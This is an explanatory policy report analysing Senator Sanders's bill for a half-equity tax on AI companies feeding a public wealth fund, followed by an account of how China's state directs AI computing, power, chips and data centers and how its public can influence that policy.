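
Sanders mostly talks about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the bill's definitions cover much more than developers. The table gives likely examples, which do not come from the bill.

| Type of business | What the definition includes | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers | Sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW with very dense server racks or liquid cooling | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Equinix |
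| AI computing infrastructure | Chips, and products containing them, for AI data centers or for large-scale training and use of models | Nvidia, AMD, Micron, Dell |
| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| Advanced robotics | Machines that use AI to work partly or fully on their own, for commercial or industrial purposes | Makers of warehouse robots |

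The bill covers data centers and chip companies. It has no separate category for cloud computing, but the big cloud companies would owe the tax because they run AI data centers. A firm that rents out simple web servers from small, air-cooled buildings would not owe it. The five companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI compute are all covered, so the bill as written covers most of the hardware as well as the models.

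The bill's definitions are loose enough that they could cover electricity suppliers such as Georgia Power, because they include any business engaged in activities "related to" AI data centers. The Treasury would presumably write regulations that exclude electricity companies, but the bill doesn't require it to. Intel would also be an unusual case, because the fund's half, added to the shares the Commerce Department already holds, would give the government a majority.

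The tax applies to "any corporation or partnership" and is not explicitly limited to American ones. In practice, the Treasury could hardly force TSMC or ASML to issue shares, so the fund would hold no stake in the companies that form the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain.

### From $7 trillion to $1,000 a person

In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator estimates that a yearly payout of 5 percent could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The division is correct. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of about 340 million people. (Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) has the wrong period in its headline. A monthly $1,000 would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of the fund.)

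The $7 trillion figure is harder to defend because it requires the companies to be worth $14 trillion in total. The Associated Press (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, and OpenAI's funding round in March valued it at $852 billion. Half of their combined value is about $0.9 trillion, so most of the fund would have to be shares in chip and cloud companies. If those companies' lobbyists persuaded Congress to narrow the definition to AI developers, most of the $1,000 would disappear.

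It's also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill lets Congress spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year but doesn't require any company to pay a dividend. A company pays the same dividend on every share, so the fund could receive $350 billion only if the companies paid out $700 billion in total. The companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Many technology companies pay 1 percent of their value or less, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable in June, according to *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026).

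| Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person if companies pay 5 percent | If they pay 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | $1,029 | $206 |
| $3.5 trillion | $515 | $103 |
| $0.9 trillion (OpenAI and Anthropic only) | $134 | $27 |

The fund could also raise cash by selling shares, but it would then lose its half of the votes in the first year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund couldn't sell at all, but the bill's text only bars payouts that would require a sale.

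Asked about companies without profits, Sanders told reporters that the public can't lose money on shares it gets for free. That is true of the Treasury, and it answers much of the concern in Prospect, a British magazine, that the state would be accepting a share of "wildly expensive businesses." But savers and pension funds that own AI stock would lose half of it. On Sanders's figures, each person's equal part of the fund is worth about $20,600, so anyone with less than about $41,000 invested in the affected companies would gain on paper. Most Americans have less than that invested, though they couldn't sell their part of the fund or leave it to their children.

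### What half the votes can do

Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on company boards, but his bill might give it considerably more. The bill directs the commission to take as many seats as its shares allow. The candidates with the most votes usually win, some private shareholders never vote, and the rest rarely agree, so an owner of half the votes could often fill every seat. The government would have less power over mergers and changes to a company's charter. Under Delaware law, which governs many of these companies, these normally need a majority of all shares, so an owner of exactly half can block them but can't approve them alone.

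Founders often keep control through special shares with extra votes, but the tax applies to each class of stock separately, so the fund would still get half the votes. Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder owns 10 million special shares with ten votes each. The founder has half the votes with 9 percent of the stock. The fund would get 100 million ordinary shares and 10 million special ones, giving it half the votes and leaving the founder with a quarter. If the company could pay entirely in ordinary shares, the fund would have only 35 percent of the votes. Taxing each class separately would also produce a deadlock at Anthropic, where an outside trust holds a special class of stock that elects most of the directors, because the fund and the trust would each have half of that class.

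Shareholders don't decide which model to train or how to test it. Directors hire the chief executive and approve the largest investments, and executives make most of the other decisions. If the fund's representatives had half the seats on a board, they could block a new data center, but they couldn't order more safety research over the other half's objections. With a majority they could replace the chief executive, though researchers who disliked the new one could leave.

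Directors normally have to serve the interests of the company and its shareholders, and a director who gives up profit to save jobs elsewhere in the economy could face a lawsuit. The bill protects the fund's representatives from such suits. It directs them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, without ranking these goals. The representatives would have no duty to make the companies profitable.

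One clause seriously limits how the commission could use its votes to influence AI. It may not use its shares in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. This is sensible, because a single owner with half of every competitor could run the industry as a cartel. But if the commission wanted to delay the next generation of training runs for six months and did so only at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would overtake OpenAI. Delaying all three would very likely break the rule, because AI companies compete largely through how soon they release stronger models. Sanders says the American people must be able to slow AI down, but slowing the whole industry would still require a separate law.

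### The commission and the president

The Independent Commission for Democratic AI would have seven members, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm for five-year terms. The president would have to choose the chair and the members representing labor, AI expertise and national security from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader. The vice chair and the experts on fund management and privacy would have to come from lists drawn up by the speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members couldn't own stock in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they couldn't take a job with one for five years after leaving.

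These rules restrain a president fairly well at the start, but less so if the president's party also leads both chambers, because the minority party has no list of its own. A president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but this protection is weaker than it looks. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions with similar protection, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out while their lawsuits continued. The commission would control half the votes in companies whose products influence what people read and how the military plans. A president who could dismiss its members at will would have more power over AI than any official has today, and could use it to favor friendly companies or make chatbots less critical of the government.

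Supporters can answer that a few unelected executives already hold this power. This is a good argument for some public check, but it doesn't show that the White House should have so much influence over it. The president's own finances are another problem, because the bill bans commissioners from owning AI stock but not the president who nominates them. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel stock in March, months after the government's stake had sent the price up. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the assets in a trust.

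Ordinary people would have no vote on how the commission uses the shares. They could elect the president and senators, who would choose the commissioners. The commissioners would then choose company directors, who would supervise executives. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, which would help voters follow what it does. The other main disclosure is a yearly report on what commissioners do as company directors, but the bill forbids commissioners to be company directors, a drafting mistake that would leave the report empty if the bill is read literally.

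### How Norway and Alaska own without directing

Sanders compares his proposed fund to those of Norway and Alaska, but both of those funds were designed to keep politicians out of company decisions. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion and invests only abroad. It may hold no more than 10 percent of the votes in any company, and on average it owns about 1.5 percent. It does vote at shareholder meetings, and it publishes its votes beforehand. It voted against Elon Musk's pay packages at Tesla in 2024 and 2025, but shareholders approved both.

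Norway also owns 67 percent of the oil company Equinor, which is closer to what Sanders wants. The government could direct Equinor but leaves commercial decisions to the board, and it has voted with the board against climate proposals from other shareholders. One ministry manages the shares and another regulates the oil industry. A majority owner can therefore stay out of commercial decisions, but Norway has done so only because successive governments have wanted to. A commission that followed Norway's example would collect dividends but give up the influence that makes the bill different from a tax.

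Alaska's fund pays residents but gives them no votes in oil companies. The state puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the fund, which invests around the world and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. By the bill's figures, the dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Since 2016, governors and legislators have often paid less than the traditional formula provides, and Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like other spending. Sanders's payments would also need one. Because legislators could cut the payments every year, they would do little to replace the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose along with their work.

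According to Leddy's summary in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute sees a more basic difference in that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares in companies that others built. Sanders replies that human knowledge is a public resource too. The comparison with oil is imperfect, since training a model on a book doesn't use the book up. But it is reasonable to say that writers and programmers contributed something valuable and that most got nothing for it.

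### A government that profits from AI

Several critics on the right worry about how ownership would affect the government. Kimball (2026) writes in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the bill would give the government reasons to make sure AI companies never fail. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Reuters (*Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, 2026) that a government with such a stake focuses on making its investment pay off instead of protecting the public interest. DeHaven adds that the government also buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from general revenue.

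The same concern applies to voters, who might oppose a safety rule that reduced their payments. Alaskans have strongly defended their dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent rejected using part of the fund's earnings to pay for government. But on Sanders's figures, a rule that cut the value of every AI company by 10 percent would cost each person only about $100 a year, and few people would accept a serious risk to their job or safety for that. Congress would have $35 billion less to spend each year, and if that money already paid for health care or housing, legislators would have to find it elsewhere. The conflict of interest is therefore probably stronger for the government than for the public.

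### Investment and the Constitution

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Analysts interviewed by The Center Square, a news service, predicted that AI companies would move abroad. Under the bill, a company that moves still counts as American if its shareholders from before the move own more than half of it, or if its managers mostly stay in the United States and it does significant business there. An exception covers companies with substantial business in their new home country.

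These rules work better on established companies than on new ones. A startup could incorporate in Canada, or stop growing just below $200 million in sales so that its owners don't have to give up half the company. Supporters can point out that data centers are hard to move, and that a company abroad would still want American customers and American chips, which can't be exported to many countries without a license. For these reasons, few of today's leading companies would leave quickly. The more serious problem is the effect on new investment, because investors would expect to share half of any later success with the government.

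The tax might also be unconstitutional. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be impossible for an industry concentrated in a few of them. Income taxes are exempt, and so are excises, which are taxes on an activity. Sanders calls his tax an excise on AI activity, and in 1911 the Supreme Court accepted a corporate tax as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But that tax was 1 percent of income, while this one is half of the company's value, which looks a lot like a direct tax on property.

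Owners could also argue that the government was taking their property without paying for it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop under a federal program meant to support prices. But courts rarely treat a genuine tax as a taking, so the outcome would depend largely on whether judges accepted that the measure was a tax. The present court would probably be skeptical. A smaller cash tax would be much safer legally.

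### Control without ownership, and people abroad

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, has long argued that the largest technology companies control smaller companies they don't own, because those companies depend on them for cloud computing, research and software. Microsoft, for example, influenced OpenAI for years as its main cloud supplier without having a vote on its board. If control works this way, the government could own half of a developer while the developer's cloud supplier still controlled it. Sanders's broad definition partly answers this objection, because the fund would own half of the cloud suppliers as well. But the fund's directors would still learn about a company's models mainly from the executives they were supposed to supervise.

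Sanders argues that AI belongs to humanity because it draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity." By that reasoning, a novelist in Nigeria or a programmer in India has a claim too, but the bill would pay only people in the United States and give nobody else a vote. Sanders could reply that Congress answers to Americans, and that half-ownership by 340 million people is fairer than ownership by a few thousand. Other governments could tax AI companies' sales in their own countries, but if they also claimed shares in a company that the US had already taken half of, private owners would be left with very little.

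### The White House talks on smaller stakes

The Trump administration was discussing public stakes in AI companies before Sanders published his bill. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* first reported the talks, which focused on shares that companies would give up voluntarily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately pitched the idea to officials for months, according to Fortune (2026). A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not taking part. In June Trump promised that the public would become "very rich" and said he would soon meet "the top 12 or 15 executives" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts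 for children.

By July Altman was proposing that every leading American developer contribute 5 percent of its stock to a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or $125 for each American. At the 5 percent payout Sanders assumes, each person would receive about $6 a year. Sanders told the Associated Press that executives who offer so little may hope to "buy off the public."

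Altman made his offer just after Washington had delayed one of OpenAI's models, which illustrates the conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit such releases. A 5 percent stake would create that interest without giving the government enough votes to block anything. Anthropic is exploring a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI sector. This would avoid some of the problem because the government would collect money without becoming an owner, but its tax revenue would still rise when AI companies do well.

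Sanders's bill has made little progress. In August BillTrack50 (2026) listed him as its only sponsor and showed no action since June 18, when the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee. The progressive group MoveOn supports it with a petition, *Tell Congress*. Altman told Sanders that he agreed with public ownership in principle but couldn't accept 50 percent. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again. Trump could also veto it if Congress passed it. Sanders and Trump agree on payments to the public but disagree about giving the public votes in company decisions, so a compromise would most likely keep the payments and leave those decisions to the present owners.

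## China's state direction of computing and power

China's government already owns the electricity grid, finances chip factories, and decides where large data centers should go and which foreign chips companies may buy. No other government discussed so far has as many of these powers. Senator Sanders would need a new tax and a new commission just to give Washington a say inside AI companies. If state control naturally led to public control, one would expect to find public control in China.

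### Who owns and directs what

| Part of the supply chain | Main owners | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and the regional government of Inner Mongolia | The central planning agency, which sets charges for carrying power |
| Fabs | SMIC and smaller firms, with large state shareholdings | Company managers, who depend on state money |
| Data centers | State telecoms companies, private technology companies and local governments | The planning agency and local officials |
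| AI models | Mostly private companies | The companies, within censorship and registration rules |

State Grid alone delivers electricity to more than 1.1 billion people. The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), does part of the work of Georgia's utility commission, but its officials are unelected and answer to the cabinet. Grid companies also build for AI when the government wants them to. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes local governments and national power companies developing new energy infrastructure to support some inland sites.

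In chip production, the state acts mainly as an investor. Its national chip fund has raised about 690 billion yuan (around $100 billion) in three rounds since 2014, the last and largest in 2024. The total is nearly twice the funding in the American CHIPS Act. The finance ministry and state-owned banks supplied much of the money. The fund and a state-owned telecoms group each own part of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, although no shareholder has a majority. In 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption inspectors investigated the fund's chief and several other managers.

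The telecoms companies are a more direct tool. China Mobile, which the central government controls, has contracts for more than 7 GW of AI data centers, according to *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. That is more than twice the capacity of OpenAI's planned campus near Savannah.

Local governments provide land and subsidies. An American developer often has to request rezoning at a public hearing, but in China the state owns urban land and officials can take over farmland in return for compensation. Zhongwei, a city in the northwestern region of Ningxia, moved farmers to make way for an industrial park that was supposed to help Ningxia expand from 30,000 server racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025, according to MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats*.

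### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's computing demand is in rich eastern cities, while much of its wind and solar power is in the west. In 2022 the government launched a program called "East Data, West Computing" to place data centers near that power. The National Development and Reform Commission named eight hubs and estimated the cost at up to 400 billion yuan, Sixth Tone reported. Western centers were to handle work that can wait, such as storage and offline analysis, while eastern centers would keep work that needs a fast response.

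The program has moved less computing than its name suggests. In the ChinaTalk newsletter article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, Irene and Nick point out that three of the eight hubs surround Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and a fourth covers the big cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The top three provinces in a government research institute's 2025 ranking were Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all in the east, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

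Part of the reason is that electricity is a small share of the cost of AI. The NDRC had justified the program by saying power can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But chips and construction cost far more than operation, and ChinaTalk estimates electricity accounts for only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400 MW site. Halving the power price would therefore save about 2.5 percent of that cost, which a company can easily lose through slow connections or a shortage of engineers.

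Inner Mongolia has done better because it offers cheap power close to Beijing. Signals from there reach the capital in 5 milliseconds or less, and green electricity costs about 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in the region by mid-2026, investing more than 200 billion yuan.

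Electricity doesn't limit Chinese AI the way it limits data centers in Dublin. Data centers use 1.68 percent of China's electricity, compared with 23 percent in Ireland, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. The state's control of the grid is therefore less important for AI than its control over chips.

### Idle centers and the official totals

Zhongwei's data centers were two-thirds idle in 2021, the year before the national program began. Local officials built data centers despite the idle capacity because the projects raised investment figures and could help their careers. Reuters reported (Malay Mail, 2025) that state investment in computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Four sources told Reuters that centers were using about 20 to 30 percent of their capacity.

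Some centers were even emptier. ChinaTalk cites a state newspaper's report that one western city had filled less than half of its center's racks and was using less than 30 percent of the installed servers. At most 15 percent of the planned capacity was therefore in use. The center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

The central government began to correct this in 2025. The NDRC reviewed the whole sector, tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. Developers must now show that they have customers and will meet a minimum utilization rate. According to The Strategist, the general target is 60 percent, and cities whose existing centers run below 50 percent shouldn't get new large ones. Reuters counted more than 100 cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Many of these came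 before the new rules, so falling returns probably caused more of them than the NDRC did.

Yet official capacity has grown enormously. Chinese agencies usually count AI computing in EFLOPS, or quintillions of operations per second, at 16-bit precision. An H100 performs 989 trillion such operations per second, which allows a rough conversion:

| Date | Official AI capacity | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
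| June 2025 | 789 EFLOPS | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.2 million |
| 2030 (planned) | 9,800 EFLOPS | 9.9 million |

The December figure comes from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The first row follows from the 177 percent annual growth that China Daily reports for June 2026. On these numbers, China as a whole had slightly less AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone.

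Even this may be too generous. The totals imply that China added the equivalent of 800,000 H100s in six months, at a time when Beijing was discouraging purchases from Nvidia and an American official had put Huawei's output for the whole year at no more than 200,000 chips. The figures come from two agencies that may count differently, so some of the growth could reflect a difference in method rather than new capacity.

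China can have idle servers and a shortage of computing at the same time. A developer that wants to train a large model needs thousands of matching chips with fast connections, which a half-empty center in Gansu with a mix of Nvidia and Huawei processors can't offer. The industry ministry hopes to link public centers into a single national cloud by 2028, which would help small users but wouldn't turn scattered chips into one large cluster. The 20 to 30 percent estimate is also from mid-2025, and demand has risen since. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, but the figures China Daily reported from the event covered capacity, not how much of it was in use.

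### Pressure over foreign chips

While Washington was deciding which chips China could buy, Beijing was also restricting their use. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report, describes a rule issued two months later for data centers that had received any state money. Officials ordered sites less than 30 percent complete to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

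The order was broad, because most Chinese data centers have had some state funding, and AI projects have drawn more than $100 billion of it since 2021. At least one private developer in the northwest had to put its project on hold. Regulators never published the order, which makes it hard for companies to challenge, and Reuters' sources didn't know whether it applied in every province.

Nvidia said at the time that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent in 2022 to zero. Beijing caused only part of that drop, since American export controls had already barred Nvidia's best products. The period after President Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025 is a clearer test of Beijing's influence. In May 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H200 had not yet brought in any revenue from China. In July, the head of the US export bureau told Congress that only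 a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

Chinese AI developers were short of computing power by then, and Beijing made a small concession. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some Nvidia H200s if they stated how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the purchases as a temporary way to ease a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

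ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips that summer, although the United States had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, where they wouldn't take sales from Chinese chipmakers. (Since November, American rules on remote access have made that harder too.)

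Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or less than 4 percent of China's official capacity in June. Because US approval was still in place, Beijing's reluctance is the more likely reason shipments stopped.

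This policy slows Chinese AI development, because each refused H200 is a chip that a Chinese developer wanted and could legally have bought, and SMIC can't yet make enough replacements. The government has accepted slower progress now in order to build a domestic chip industry. That may prove wise, but a handful of officials made the choice, and they have never fully explained their reasons to the public.

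### Cheaper power and computing vouchers

Chinese AI chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so the restrictions raised companies' power bills. Several technology groups complained to regulators. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used domestic chips, the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

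Suppose a domestic chip needs 40 percent more electricity than an Nvidia chip. If electricity would have been 5 percent of the cost of an Nvidia-based site, using domestic chips raises that to 7 percent, and the subsidy reduces it to 3.5 percent. The operator spends slightly less on electricity than it would have with Nvidia chips, but the saving is too small to make anyone choose a worse chip. The subsidy mostly compensates companies for using the domestic chips Beijing had already chosen for them.

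Computing vouchers, which work much like Canada's, help the data centers' customers instead. Local governments introduced them in 2023, and Shanghai announced a round worth 600 million yuan in July 2025. At $2 per GPU hour, that would buy roughly 42 million hours, about seven times as many as the Swiss team used to train Apertus.

Vouchers can fill idle centers and help small firms, but provinces have used them to compete with each other. The Strategist notes that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer places can afford, which makes eastern cities more attractive to AI companies. The vouchers were therefore working against another state program, meant to move computing west.

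### What private developers still decide

China's best-known models come from private companies. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that had bought its own chips, rather than a state plan. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot also choose the size and design of their models and whether to publish the weights. At a November 2026 press conference, NDRC officials promised to strengthen companies' leading role in innovation and to let them lead national research projects, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

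The state limits those choices by requiring companies to register public chatbots with the internet regulator and keep them within the party's political lines. Its current five-year plan also prioritizes AI Plus, a program that aims to integrate AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). This industrial policy favors cheap models that factories and hospitals can use, although market demand also pushes companies toward such models.

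Government pressure over hardware can affect AI research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The attempt failed, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, and the release was delayed. The government's pressure affected when a leading model came out, but apparently did not decide what it would be like. The government could probably do more. It approves chip purchases one company at a time and asks what the chips are for, so it could easily attach conditions on safety or content to its approvals.

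### How people can affect these decisions

The most formal route is consultation. China's legislature normally opens draft laws to comments from anyone for about a month. NPC Observer's *Chinese Legislature Seeks Public Comment on 8 Bills* (2025) lists drafts on subjects from childcare to state-owned assets that were open until late January or early February 2026. A draft labor law drew more than 190,000 comments in 2006.

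Government departments can act much faster with policies that aren't laws. Officials gave the public one week in April 2026 to comment on a plan for industrial AI data and issued the final version on June 8, according to CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026). The 2025 rule on foreign chips had no public draft.

Comments on draft rules can change China's AI policy. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After companies and scholars criticized the draft, the version issued that July required only that developers take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. This is good evidence that the government listens to comments, though in this case it listened mostly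 to people in the industry.

Residents with a local grievance can petition a higher level of government or sue over a specific decision, such as the seizure of their land. Petitions work best when they embarrass a local official in front of superiors, so local officials have often tried to stop petitioners from reaching Beijing.

Competition among provinces is a fourth route, though it mostly benefits investors. A company that dislikes the terms in Guizhou can go to Inner Mongolia, but a farmer in Zhongwei or a taxpayer whose city has borrowed to build an empty data center has no such choice. Chinese officials cut power bills after the country's largest technology companies complained, which is the clearest case so far of a complaint leading them to change course on computing.

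### Responsiveness without elections

Some political scientists argue that a one-party state can respond to its people fairly well because its leaders fear unrest and want to know about problems before they grow. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested this in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016) by sending requests for help with welfare benefits to the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments and varying the wording at random. About a third of the counties answered an ordinary request. Counties were considerably more likely to reply if the request hinted that people might protest together or complain to a higher level of government, but not if the writer claimed to be a loyal party member.

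The government has also reversed much larger decisions. In late 2022 people in many cities protested against strict COVID controls, and Beijing dropped most of them within two weeks. In 2025 Xi Jinping criticized the rush to build computing projects, asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" State newspapers had already exposed wasteful projects, and one called the centers "blindly constructed systems divorced from actual needs." The NDRC's review, once it started, was quick compared with decisions about the Irish grid or an American rate case.

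The opposing view is that leaders make these corrections, and the public can prompt but not compel them. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in a 2013 study of millions of social media posts that censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might help people organize. Leaders can therefore learn from complaints what is wrong without letting citizens organize to insist on a remedy. The COVID controls had lasted almost three years before the protests, the economy was suffering anyway, and police later detained some of the protesters.

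Even a successful protest can leave the policy behind a project unchanged. In 2007 thousands of people in the coastal city of Xiamen marched against a planned chemical plant. The authorities held hearings and moved the plant to a poorer area nearby, where it had explosions in 2013 and 2015. Data centers in China could be moved in the same way. Projects are also displaced in democracies, but in Ohio the residents of the second site would at least get a vote.

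Leaders may also have trouble learning what people want. Surveys regularly find that more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents support the central government. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) hid individual answers by asking people only how many statements on a list they agreed with, and found support of between 50 and 70 percent. That is still a majority, but the gap means that many people conceal their views when asked directly.

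The evidence seems to support the first view for local and material complaints, such as a late welfare payment or a polluting plant. It gives little reason to think the public could change the direction of AI policy. Someone who believes China should build AI more slowly, or spend the chip fund's money on pensions, can't join a party that promises it or vote out the officials who refuse. The idle centers show how much depends on whether leaders care. Their waste was visible in 2021, but the review came four years later, when the waste threatened the government's own goals.

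This responsiveness also may not last. The county experiment suggests that officials answer partly because they fear collective action, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and policing to reduce that fear. A government that controls chips and electricity would be unusually well placed to build such systems, and China's citizens cannot vote it out if protest stops working.

### Plans for an AI law

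China has rules for chatbots, recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content, but no national AI law. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up work on comprehensive legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the plans include rules on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The cabinet's 2026 agenda had already mentioned most of this in May, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

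China's cabinet listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but no draft reached the legislature. Several deputies proposed one again in 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). Voters directly elect deputies only at the township and county levels. Each higher congress is chosen by the one below it, so national deputies are several steps removed from voters.

Rules on computing power might only standardize how data centers connect to the national cloud, or they might require companies to notify the government of large training runs, as the European Union does. Wang gave no compute threshold and no date. Because the state already has so much control over chips and data centers, it could enforce a threshold more easily than most governments. A published law would also improve on unpublished orders like the one about foreign chips, since companies and residents could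 at least see what officials were supposed to do.

Once a draft law appears, people will probably have about a month to comment. After that, a resident who thought the limits on training runs were too weak would have to persuade the government that set them to change them, because Chinese courts hear cases against individual official decisions but can't strike down a national law.
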